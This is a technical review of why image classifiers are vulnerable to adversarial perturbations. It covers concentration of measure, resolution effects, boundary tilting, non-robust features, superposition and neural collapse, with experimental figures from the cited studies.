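*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a general method for this, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) improved it by searching for error sets bounded by a single hyperplane. On artificial data from a 784-dimensional normal distribution, where the exact answer is 84.13 per cent, the improved method gave 84.18 per cent.

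On CIFAR-10, Prescott and colleagues found a set containing 5.2 per cent of test images that grew to only 6.3 per cent when expanded to include every image within an L∞ distance of 8/255. The set found by the earlier method grew to 18.1 per cent. Concentration of measure therefore does not rule out a robust accuracy of 93.7 per cent for a classifier with about 5 per cent clean error. The classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches a robust accuracy of about 74 per cent at essentially the same perturbation size. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on the collections they tested.

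This result leaves open whether L2 changes are different, because concentration is weaker under L∞ even in an evenly filled cube. Gilmer and colleagues provide some evidence on L2 changes from MNIST. They constructed an error set that contained 1 per cent of the digits and was, on average, 6.59 L2 units from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. On the same data, its errors could have been about five times farther away.

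These error sets are hypothetical, and a real classifier's errors are more constrained. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) required the errors to fall on images with uncertain labels, to match the errors of leading classifiers more closely. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy in every setting they tried. The data may therefore limit robust accuracy more than Prescott and colleagues found, though not through concentration of measure alone.

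### The same pictures at several resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and comparing them with larger photographs changes the subject matter as well as the dimension. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) avoided this by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images, which the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators.

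To estimate localisation, they put a box around all the images of a class. They aligned its sides with the class's principal components, the directions in which its images vary most, next most and so on. From the box's volume they calculated

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{n}.$$

A larger λ means stronger localisation. The typical side length is e^(−λ), where the full cube has side 1. The table gives this length, calculated from the average λ of the classes and from the λ of each whole collection.

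| Collection | One class, 32 × 32 | One class, 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 32 × 32 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Image generators | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Even at 32 by 32 pixels, a box with 3,072 sides of typical length 0.45 has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. If a class lies inside its box, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee unless the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. For the seeds at this size, that threshold is 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half the range from black to white. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

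The trend in the table is partly an artefact. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, and 96 by 96 colour pictures have 27,648 values each. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. With barely more images than dimensions, a class looks narrower in some directions than it is. For independent random images, this would add about 0.4 to λ between the smallest and largest sizes. The measured increase was 2.1 for the seeds and 1.4 for each of the other collections, so most of it would remain after that correction. However, the correction assumes independent images, and altered copies of a few hundred originals are far from independent.

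Most of the increase also appears in the whole collections. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so photographs of every kind fill less of the cube. The boxes show that images are localised, but not that one class of images is far from another.

For the attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used larger images, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained four types of network in four ways: without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with denoising, and with adversarial training. Each network was trained on only one collection at one resolution, for a total of 192 networks. An attack then altered each correctly classified image in small steps until the network misclassified it. The researchers recorded the mean squared change needed to cause an error on 90 per cent of these images.

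The next table shows this threshold for the most robust network at each size, both as a root-mean-square change in brightness steps out of 255 and as an L2 length.

| Collection | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | Steps per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Vegetable seeds | L2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food | Steps per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
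| Food | L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | Steps per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Image generators | L2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change needed to cause an error fell about 15-fold for the seeds, 6-fold for the food and 22-fold for the generators. For all 16 combinations of network and defence, a smaller change was enough at 400 pixels than at 64 on both the food and the generator images, so choosing the most robust network does not explain the trend. Errors became easier to cause as resolution rose, even though the classes became more localised.

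"Easier" here refers to the change per value. The total L2 length grew 1.3-fold to 2.6-fold between the smallest and the largest size in all three collections. Enlarging a picture from 64 to 400 pixels across would increase the L2 length of the same visible change 6.25-fold, so the larger pictures did need a fainter change. For classes with a fixed peak density, under the cube theorem, the L2 length could stay constant, which would mean a 39-fold fall in the mean squared change, but the measured falls are all smaller.

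Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also asked whether it is much harder to force a particular wrong answer than any wrong answer. They extended the cube theorem to show that if every decision region keeps at least a fixed share of the cube, the relative extra change needed shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. In the experiments, forcing a particular wrong answer raised the mean squared change by a factor of 3.8 for the seeds at 64 pixels and 2.3 at 400. The factor for the food fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but for the generators it started at 3.5 and ended at 3.9. The theorem can't explain the decreases, because it too requires a bounded peak density, which the localisation estimates contradict.

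### Why larger pictures might be easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the structure of the images or the networks. A simple construction counts against geometry. A network for 64-pixel pictures can classify 256-pixel pictures if we first average each block of four by four pixels. Averaging can't increase the root-mean-square change per value, so an attacker needs at least as large a change per value as against the original network. The combined classifier is exactly as accurate as the original network is on the shrunken pictures. Higher resolution therefore can't force classifiers to become more fragile per value, although a network that uses the extra detail may become more fragile in exchange for accuracy.

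Shafahi and colleagues use this construction to prove that enlarging images by copying pixels doesn't change the best achievable robustness per pixel. But when they enlarged MNIST digits this way, ordinary networks became much more vulnerable. With adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

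Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels across by copying pixels. Clean accuracy stayed the same but vulnerability rose, and sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the difference in vulnerability. Copying pixels adds no information and does not bring classes closer together, so the increased vulnerability in this experiment came from the trained networks.

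Real high-resolution pictures contain extra information, and shrinking them is not the best defence. In a test with 12 classes of ImageNet photographs, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness much better at the original 256 pixels than on shrunken copies. The network had evidently learned to use the fine detail robustly.

Vulnerability also depends on the kind of image. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which gives the images almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube and lowers its peak density. Another possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 classes are closer together, as the sample distances measured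 by Yang and colleagues suggest. Neither explanation depends on the number of dimensions alone.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the important quantity is the gap between the number of input values and the intrinsic dimension of the data. This would account for both stronger localisation and greater vulnerability. For two-layer networks, they prove that a wider gap does not reduce accuracy on ordinary data but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to changes that move an input off the surface on which the data lie. Higher resolution plausibly widens the gap, since it adds input values faster than it adds ways for the picture to vary. The 2026 study did not test this, and a proof for two layers may not carry over to much deeper networks.

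A robust classifier may also exist without anyone being able to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It describes learning problems in which an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn and the data contain enough information to identify a robust one, but no efficient algorithm that uses only statistical averages of the data can find the robust one. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is such a problem, but it could be one even if the classes are well separated.

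## How learned decision regions differ from class regions

Training can place the decision boundary badly even when the classes are as compact and well separated as the postulates require. Two classes in a plane show how bad a boundary can be while still classifying every point correctly. Every member of class A is at (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0), and every member of class B is at (−1, 0). The obvious boundary is the line x₁ = 0, which is one unit from every data point.

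Now turn this line about the origin until its normal, the direction at right angles to it, has tilted 89.5 degrees from x₁ towards x₂. The classifier's score becomes

$$x_1\cos 89.5^\circ + x_2\sin 89.5^\circ \approx 0.0087\,x_1 + x_2.$$

Since x₂ is 0 for all the data, the score still has the same sign as x₁ and the classifier makes no mistakes. But the line now passes within 0.009 of every data point. Changing x₂ by slightly more than that switches the answer, although x₂ has nothing to do with the class. The tolerance has fallen by a factor of about 115.

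The tilt goes unnoticed in tests only if x₂ hardly varies. If x₂ followed a bell curve, the tilted line would misclassify about 0.2 per cent of the data at a standard deviation of 0.003 and 19 per cent at 0.01.

### Boundary tilting and unnecessary features

Tanay and Griffin (2016) call this mechanism boundary tilting in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measure the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its normal and that of the nearest-average rule. They prove that if the data have no variance in some direction, any linear boundary can tilt along that direction until its adversarial examples are arbitrarily strong, without changing the label of any data point. If the variance is small but not zero, few labels change.

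To see why training might tilt a decision boundary, Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine trained on these images ignored the noise. Pushing an image across its boundary turned the black half white, so the image changed class. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5 per cent of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. The boundary tilted by only 3 degrees when the machine could leave some training images misclassified, but by 87 degrees when it had to fit them all. With the larger tilt, faint, noise-like changes were enough to fool the machine.

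The boundary between handwritten threes and sevens also tilted further as Tanay and Griffin relaxed the regularisation, the penalty that discourages a close fit to the training data. The tilt grew from 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest between these extremes, so the most tilted boundaries were overfitted. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations for the same reason.

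Overfitting of this kind should raise test error, yet very accurate networks are vulnerable too. One of Tanay and Griffin's own results also counts against a simple link with overfitting. They rescaled the digit images so that every direction had equal variance, which slightly improved test accuracy. The resulting boundary was tilted by almost 90 degrees, and changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could move an image across it. Random changes could do so too, whereas deep networks are usually robust to them.

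Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, reach a similar conclusion without using the angles. They compare the features a classifier uses with those used by an "oracle" that supplies the true labels, such as a human annotator. A classifier that uses all the oracle's features plus one unnecessary feature can be perfectly accurate but is not robust in their sense. In the worked example, x₁ is the oracle's feature and x₂ is the unnecessary one.

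This result is less alarming than it sounds because Wang and colleagues measure the size of a change in the oracle's features, so any change to x₂ alone has size zero. With a tilt of only 1 degree, an attacker has to change x₂ by 57 units to switch the answer, but this counts as a failure just as the change of 0.009 does. A feature also has to affect the answer to cause a failure. The boundary x₁ = 0 gives x₂ no weight, so changing x₂ can't switch the answer. The result therefore identifies directions in which a classifier can go wrong, but the distance to the errors depends on the tilt.

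### Isolated pockets and connected regions

Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as improbable pockets that lie close to every image, and compared them to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin turn the comparison into a rule that correctly labels a number as positive or negative only if it is irrational. They object that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

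If adversarial images lay in isolated pockets, every path from them to ordinary images with the same label would cross a decision boundary. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths that did not cross one in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They first tested the straight line between two images. If the line left the decision region, they moved its midpoint back into the region by the smallest change they could find, then repeated the procedure on each half.

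The experiment used 1,000 pairs of images of each of three kinds. Some pairs were two ordinary photographs with the same label. Others matched a photograph with an adversarial image that the network wrongly gave that label, or with random noise altered to receive it. The program found a path for every pair. An adversarial image labelled "puma" can therefore change gradually into a real photograph of a puma while the network keeps labelling it "puma".

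The paths between photographs in the same decision region were nearly straight, and a blend of two such photographs stayed in the region about 80 per cent of the time. Blends of five or more usually fell outside it, so the regions are connected but not convex. They also contain many images that do not belong to the class. For example, the decision region for cats often contains the double exposure halfway between two cat photographs.

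A connected region can still have holes, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of images that all kept the label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tested in six ImageNet classifiers. They also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was large enough for it to resolve. The method checks only sampled points, spaced roughly half a brightness step apart, so it could miss finer gaps.

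Training seems to account for some of this simplicity. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had to adjust the random networks' scores to get a variety of answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) quotes a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues that every decision region of a network is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and able to take any value. The theorem does not cover most image classifiers, because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for every negative input.

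These findings make isolated pockets an unlikely explanation, but a small change can still move a point across the boundary between connected regions. In the worked case, both decision regions are half-planes, which are simple and connected, yet every data point is within 0.009 of the boundary.

Connecting a decision region might cause some of a network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Li and colleagues suggested that networks build narrow "bridges" through uncertain territory to reach unusual training images. They removed the CIFAR-10 images that ten small networks always got wrong and trained a larger network on the rest. It became somewhat more robust but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. However, they tested robustness only with a weak one-step attack. They also did not observe any bridges directly, so the hard images could have reduced robustness in some other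 way.

### Boundaries close to the data surface

The variable x₂ in the worked case stands for a direction in which the data do not vary. Photographs seem to have many such directions, because their intrinsic dimension is far below their number of pixel values. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute much of the vulnerability to the codimension, the number of dimensions in the space minus the number in the data surface. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface while its decision boundary lies close to the surface in one of the remaining directions.

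In one experiment, networks were trained on 1,000 points from each of two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3. Up to several hundred coordinates were then added to the data, all of them zero for every point. This left the classes unchanged, but the trained networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of added coordinates grew.

A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classified almost all the images that fooled the networks. This is expected when a change affects only the empty coordinates, because a change of length h adds h² to the squared distance from every training point, so the nearest one stays nearest. Changes to these coordinates therefore cause errors in only some kinds of classifier.

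Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that between 88 and 97 per cent of the perturbations, depending on the codimension, were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circles. These angles are weaker evidence than they look. When there are no empty coordinates, the only perpendicular direction points straight at or away from the other circle, and when there are 499, even a random direction is almost always within 10 degrees of perpendicular.

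Using a batch of CIFAR-10 training images, Fawzi and colleagues estimated 200 directions in which a network's decision boundary curves most strongly. They measured the fraction of a change's length that lay in these directions, which was 0.64 for adversarial perturbations, 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two images. Adversarial perturbations thus lie disproportionately in directions in which images differ unusually little from one another, and many images share these directions.

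*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes how training could bring the decision boundary so close to the examples. It compares the boundary to a thin metal sheet. Training first hammers the sheet towards the data surface, then makes shallow dimples in it so that it passes below the examples of one class and above those of the other. The dimples can stay shallow because the score changes steeply across the surface. This makes the examples easier to fit but leaves the boundary close to all of them.

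This would explain why the perturbations are small and resemble noise. An attacker who wants a cat classified as guacamole only has to move the image a short way off the surface, not towards pictures of guacamole. Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Attacks confined to this surface needed much larger changes, which had a visible meaning. When an attack turned an 8 into a 2, for example, the part of the perturbation that lay along the surface began to open the two loops. Attacks kept off the surface needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks did.

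The evidence for the two phases of training is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. That fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, and an average distance cannot show the shape of a boundary. Some errors also lie on the data surface itself, as Gilmer and colleagues found for the high-dimensional spheres.

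The model also doesn't explain why perturbations made for one network so often fool another, which Shamir and colleagues call its main remaining problem. Two networks' decision boundaries could follow the same surface and still have their dimples on opposite sides of it.

### Predictive features that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the class in new images. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so separately trained networks learn many of the same ones. On this account, an adversarial perturbation changes these patterns without visibly changing the object, so a perturbation made for one network can also fool another.

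Shamir and colleagues describe the main experiment in a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Alter each training picture slightly so that this network assigns it to the other class.
3. Give each altered picture the label of that other class, so that everything that looks like a cat now has the label "guacamole", and the reverse.
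4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Every training label in step 4 looks wrong to a person, so a network that relied on visible shapes should classify the test cats as guacamole. The new network instead had good accuracy and recognised a large share of the cats. It must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered pictures.

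Shamir and colleagues interpret the result geometrically. The altered pictures form a slightly displaced surface on the far side of the first network's boundary. A new network whose boundary first moves close to this surface, and then bends to fit the new labels, ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first. In their view, the perturbations carry information about the first network's boundary, which explains the result without dividing features into robust and non-robust ones.

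In the worked case, the attack moves the point (1, 0) to about (1, −0.017) and labels it B, and moves (−1, 0) to about (−1, 0.017) and labels it A. The widest-margin line between the relabelled points is almost vertical and gets both original points wrong. A new linear classifier gets the originals right only if its boundary, too, is tilted by more than 89 degrees from vertical, so this explanation has to assume that tilt. The experiment therefore shows that networks rely more on a tiny, consistent difference than on a large visible one, however we describe it.

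In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue that Ilyas and colleagues define a feature too generally to say much about a data set, since any function from images to numbers qualifies. Prach and Lampert instead looked for faint but useful directions in CIFAR-10. They sorted its 3,072 directions by how much the images vary along them, kept only some, and trained ordinary networks on what was left.

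| Directions kept, in order of variance | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

The 16 strongest directions contain most of the variation but little information about the class, while directions with 2 per cent of the variation are enough to classify most images, where guessing would score 10 per cent. A small perturbation can overwrite much of the signal in these weak directions. The signal also works on test images, so a network that uses it is not simply overfitting, contrary to what Tanay and Griffin's account would suggest. Their geometry still applies, because a boundary that uses weak directions has to tilt towards them.

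### Features that share directions inside the network

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network typically represents a feature, such as the presence of wheels, as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If the network needs more features than that, some of them must overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

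$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Features that overlap with a target feature interfere with its reading. The total interference stays small on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If ninety features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.45 to the target's reading.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input contained separate pieces of evidence for every class, and the true class was the one with the most total evidence, so the researchers could check whether changing an input had also changed its true class. The network had to compress the evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

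The attacks matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. This match is weak evidence about superposition because the network was linear and the attack followed its gradient, so the two directions should agree whether or not the features overlap. Stronger evidence came from giving the layer one dimension per class, which removed the overlap, after which 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With the layer's size fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose.

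The account also gives a specific reason why attacks on one network work on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations among the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network. For each successful attack, they measured how much the scores changed for all classes except the original and the new one, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with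 ten dimensions, so overlap between class directions can't be the main reason for them there. Features in earlier layers might still overlap, but the experiment did not measure this.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis present it as at least one cause, and suggest that perturbations look like noise because they act on many unrelated features at once. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the evidence from deep networks is less direct than that from small models, because it rests on correlations at the output rather than on features recovered from inside the network.

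### Why training need not find a robust classifier

Separated classes always permit a robust classifier, but the training sample may not contain enough information to find it. Prach and Lampert prove this with an artificial task. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a table φ, filled in by coin tosses, assigns a label to every combination of them:

$$y=\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),\qquad x_d=\delta y,$$

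where δ is a small number. The last coordinate thus repeats the label in a very faint form.

Accuracy is easy on this task because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the right label. There is also a robust classifier, which ignores the last coordinate, rounds each of the others to +1 or −1, and looks up the label in the table. It is still correct after any change with an L2 length below 1.

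Learning that classifier, however, requires learning the table. With 1,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert set d to 17, which gives the table 65,536 entries. The examples cover at most 1,000 of them. An attacker can erase the last coordinate with a change of length δ, and any learning method must then guess the label for every combination it has not seen. No method can have an average robust accuracy above 51 per cent over all possible tables. The same limit holds for 50,000 examples if the inputs have 23 coordinates.

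The classes are separated but not compact, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's grid with coin-toss labels. Inputs from different classes differ in at least one of the first 16 coordinates, so they are at least 2 units apart and r is at least 1. But every combination of values in those coordinates needs its own cell, so by the cell bound it would take about 2.4 million examples to bring the nearest-neighbour rule's expected error below 1 per cent. In the last coordinate alone, each class is a single point, but the two points are only 2δ apart. The classes are therefore compact in the last coordinate and widely separated in the first 16, but robust learning needs both properties in the same set of coordinates.

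Unlimited computing power would not remove this obstacle, unlike the computational one described in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

Adversarial training supplies extra examples near the data, but these may cover very little of the space where a classifier has to be right. To withstand changes of size ε, it has to be right within ε of the whole data surface, not just within ε of the training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared these two volumes for a flat, two-dimensional surface in d dimensions. Even if balls of radius ε around the training examples cover the surface, they fill at most about π/d of the space within ε of it, or about 0.6 per cent in 500 dimensions.

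They also trained networks adversarially on two parallel planes, using 450 examples, and could still fool the networks with changes smaller than those used in training. More examples helped, but even with 6,498 the networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using the original 450.

Prach and Lampert looked for signs of the same difficulty in CIFAR-10. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which make it easy to prove that an answer stays the same under a given change to the image. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is correct and provably remains correct under any change to the image with an L2 norm of up to 0.14.

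The networks could fit the training images almost perfectly with guaranteed robustness but did much worse on test images, so limited capacity did not explain the poor results. The architecture did not explain them either, since a single design reached either 93.2 per cent clean accuracy or 61.7 per cent certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss function used in training.

Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, going from 62 to 92 per cent would take six more doublings, or 3.2 million images. It would probably take more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

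This trend does not prove that photographs resemble the coin-toss table. People evidently learn the regularities that photograph labels follow, and a better method might learn them from fewer examples. But CIFAR-10 does share one feature with the artificial task. When Prach and Lampert kept only the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones from 513 onwards, an ordinary network still reached 86 per cent test accuracy, while robust training on the same images reached only 35 per cent robust accuracy.

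## Compact classes in a network's internal features

Niemann's postulates apply to the features that a classifier works on. In 1983 a designer chose those features, but a deep network computes its own. Its earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), and its last layer is a linear classifier applied to this list. The network therefore has a feature space separate from the space of pixels, and classes that are scattered in one can be compact in the other. After ordinary training, the classes are almost perfectly compact in the network's feature space, at least for the training images, but tiny changes to the pixels still make the network misclassify images.

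### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the common practice of training on after a network classifies practically every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall when no errors are left. During this phase, the last-layer features moved towards a simple arrangement that they named neural collapse. They tracked it with four measurements:

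1. The scatter of the features around their class average, relative to the scatter of the class averages themselves, falls towards zero.
2. The class averages end up equally far from their common centre, with the same angle between every two of them.
3. The last layer's weights for a class point in the same direction as that class's average, seen from the centre.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest to h(x).

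Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two is 96.4 degrees. A wider common angle is impossible. If C vectors of length 1 all make the angle θ with each other, the squared length of their sum is

$$C+C(C-1)\cos\theta\;\ge\;0,$$

so the cosine cannot be below −1/(C − 1), and in neural collapse it approaches this limit. Papyan and colleagues also proved that an ideal designer would choose the same arrangement. Suppose each feature vector is a class point, at most one unit from the origin, plus a little random noise. As the noise shrinks, the error rate of a linear classifier falls fastest if the class points are equally spaced in this way.

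This is the compactness postulate without Niemann's "reasonably". The intra-class distance goes to zero, while the classes are as far apart as their distance from the centre allows. A class that has shrunk to a single point also has every property that went by the name of compactness earlier, from being closed and bounded to having a small volume. And after all its layers, the network ends with the nearest-average rule that graded the coffee beans. (Neural collapse has nothing to do with model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out.)

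The collapse concerns training images, though. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of CIFAR-10 test images do not collapse, and describes several settings in which a stronger collapse on the training images accompanied worse test performance. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the extra training raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks. The features of a new image usually lie around its class point, not on it.

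Papyan and colleagues also concluded that the collapse makes networks more robust. For each combination of network and image collection, they took 100 test images and searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, measured as a fraction of the image's length. This fraction grew during the extra training, with a median gain of 0.025 and a mean gain of 0.245, so a few combinations account for much of the improvement. To explain the gain, they argue on theoretical grounds that equally spaced class points do not amplify noise more in one direction than in another. That argument covers noise in the last layer, not the changes an attacker makes to the pixels.

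### Collapsed features under attack

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 until the features had collapsed, then made adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value to the training images. Accuracy on these images fell from 100 per cent to zero. Random noise of about the same size hardly affected the collapse.

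Under attack, the features of images from the same true class no longer formed a tight cluster, and the class averages were no longer equally spaced. But when Su and colleagues grouped the altered images by the network's incorrect prediction, much of the original structure reappeared. The average feature direction of images misclassified as frogs was around 11 degrees from that of real frogs, compared with 96 degrees between two classes. The features had moved from near one class average to near another, although the attack was designed only to make the correct answer less likely and could have left them in the empty space between classes.

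Su and colleagues got a different result with adversarial training. They trained other networks on altered images until the networks classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack. The features of unaltered and altered images then collapsed towards the same equally spaced points, although those of the altered images stayed more spread out.

Collapsed features are neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. A different robust training method, called TRADES, shows that they are not necessary. It trains on the unaltered images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its altered copy. Both parts of the loss went to zero, yet the features were roughly ten times as spread out as after adversarial training and never approached equal spacing.

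| Training | Unaltered training images | Altered training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Collapsed | Features near the points of wrong classes |
| Adversarial | Collapsed | Collapsed towards the same points, with more spread |
| TRADES | Not collapsed | Not collapsed |

On test images, the pattern under attack disappeared even after adversarial training. Robust accuracy on these images was below 40 per cent, so most of the altered images had features on the wrong side of a boundary.

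### Margin and stretch

Compact features fail to protect a network because an attacker moves the image, and the network decides how far the features move in response. Let m be the distance from h(x) to the nearest point in the network's feature space where the last layer changes its answer, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of h. If an altered image x′ gets a different answer, its features must have moved by at least m. They cannot have moved by more than L times the change in the pixels, so

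$$m\;\le\;\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2\;\le\;L\,\|x'-x\|_2,$$

and therefore

$$\text{distance to the boundary in input space}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{L}.$$

Suppose two class points are 10 units apart and an image's features lie exactly on one of them. The boundary is halfway, so the margin m is 5. If the network stretches changes to the image by a factor of at most L = 10, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. A change of 0.5 reaches the boundary if the network stretches it by the full factor of 10 toward the other class. With a stretch of 100, a change of 0.05 is enough, even though the classes are just as compact. Without a limit on L, compactness in the network's features does not guarantee that small pixel changes will leave the answer unchanged. The family of networks in *CÆNL*, with identical features but very different robustness, was an extreme case.

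Moving the class points further apart does not help by itself either. Multiplying every feature by 10 raises the margin from 5 to 50, but it also multiplies the stretch by 10, so the ratio stays the same. The continuity of h does not help, since a continuous map can be very steep.

The experiment with collapsed features allows a rough estimate of the steepness. An L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image. In units where the class points are 10 apart, features that move from one class point to another travel at least 5.7 times as far as the pixels did. Random noise of about the same length barely moved the features, so the stretch in a typical direction must be far smaller, and an average stretch measured with random noise would be a poor guide to the worst case.

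How small could L be? Take two images of different classes that are 2r apart in pixel space. To put their features 10 units apart, the network has to stretch the difference by at least 10/(2r), and then m/L is at most

$$5\div\frac{10}{2r}=r.$$

This is the same limit that r-separation set for every classifier. A network with perfectly collapsed features can be as robust as the separation between classes allows, but only if it stretches the closest pairs from different classes no more than necessary. It can shrink differences within a class by any amount.

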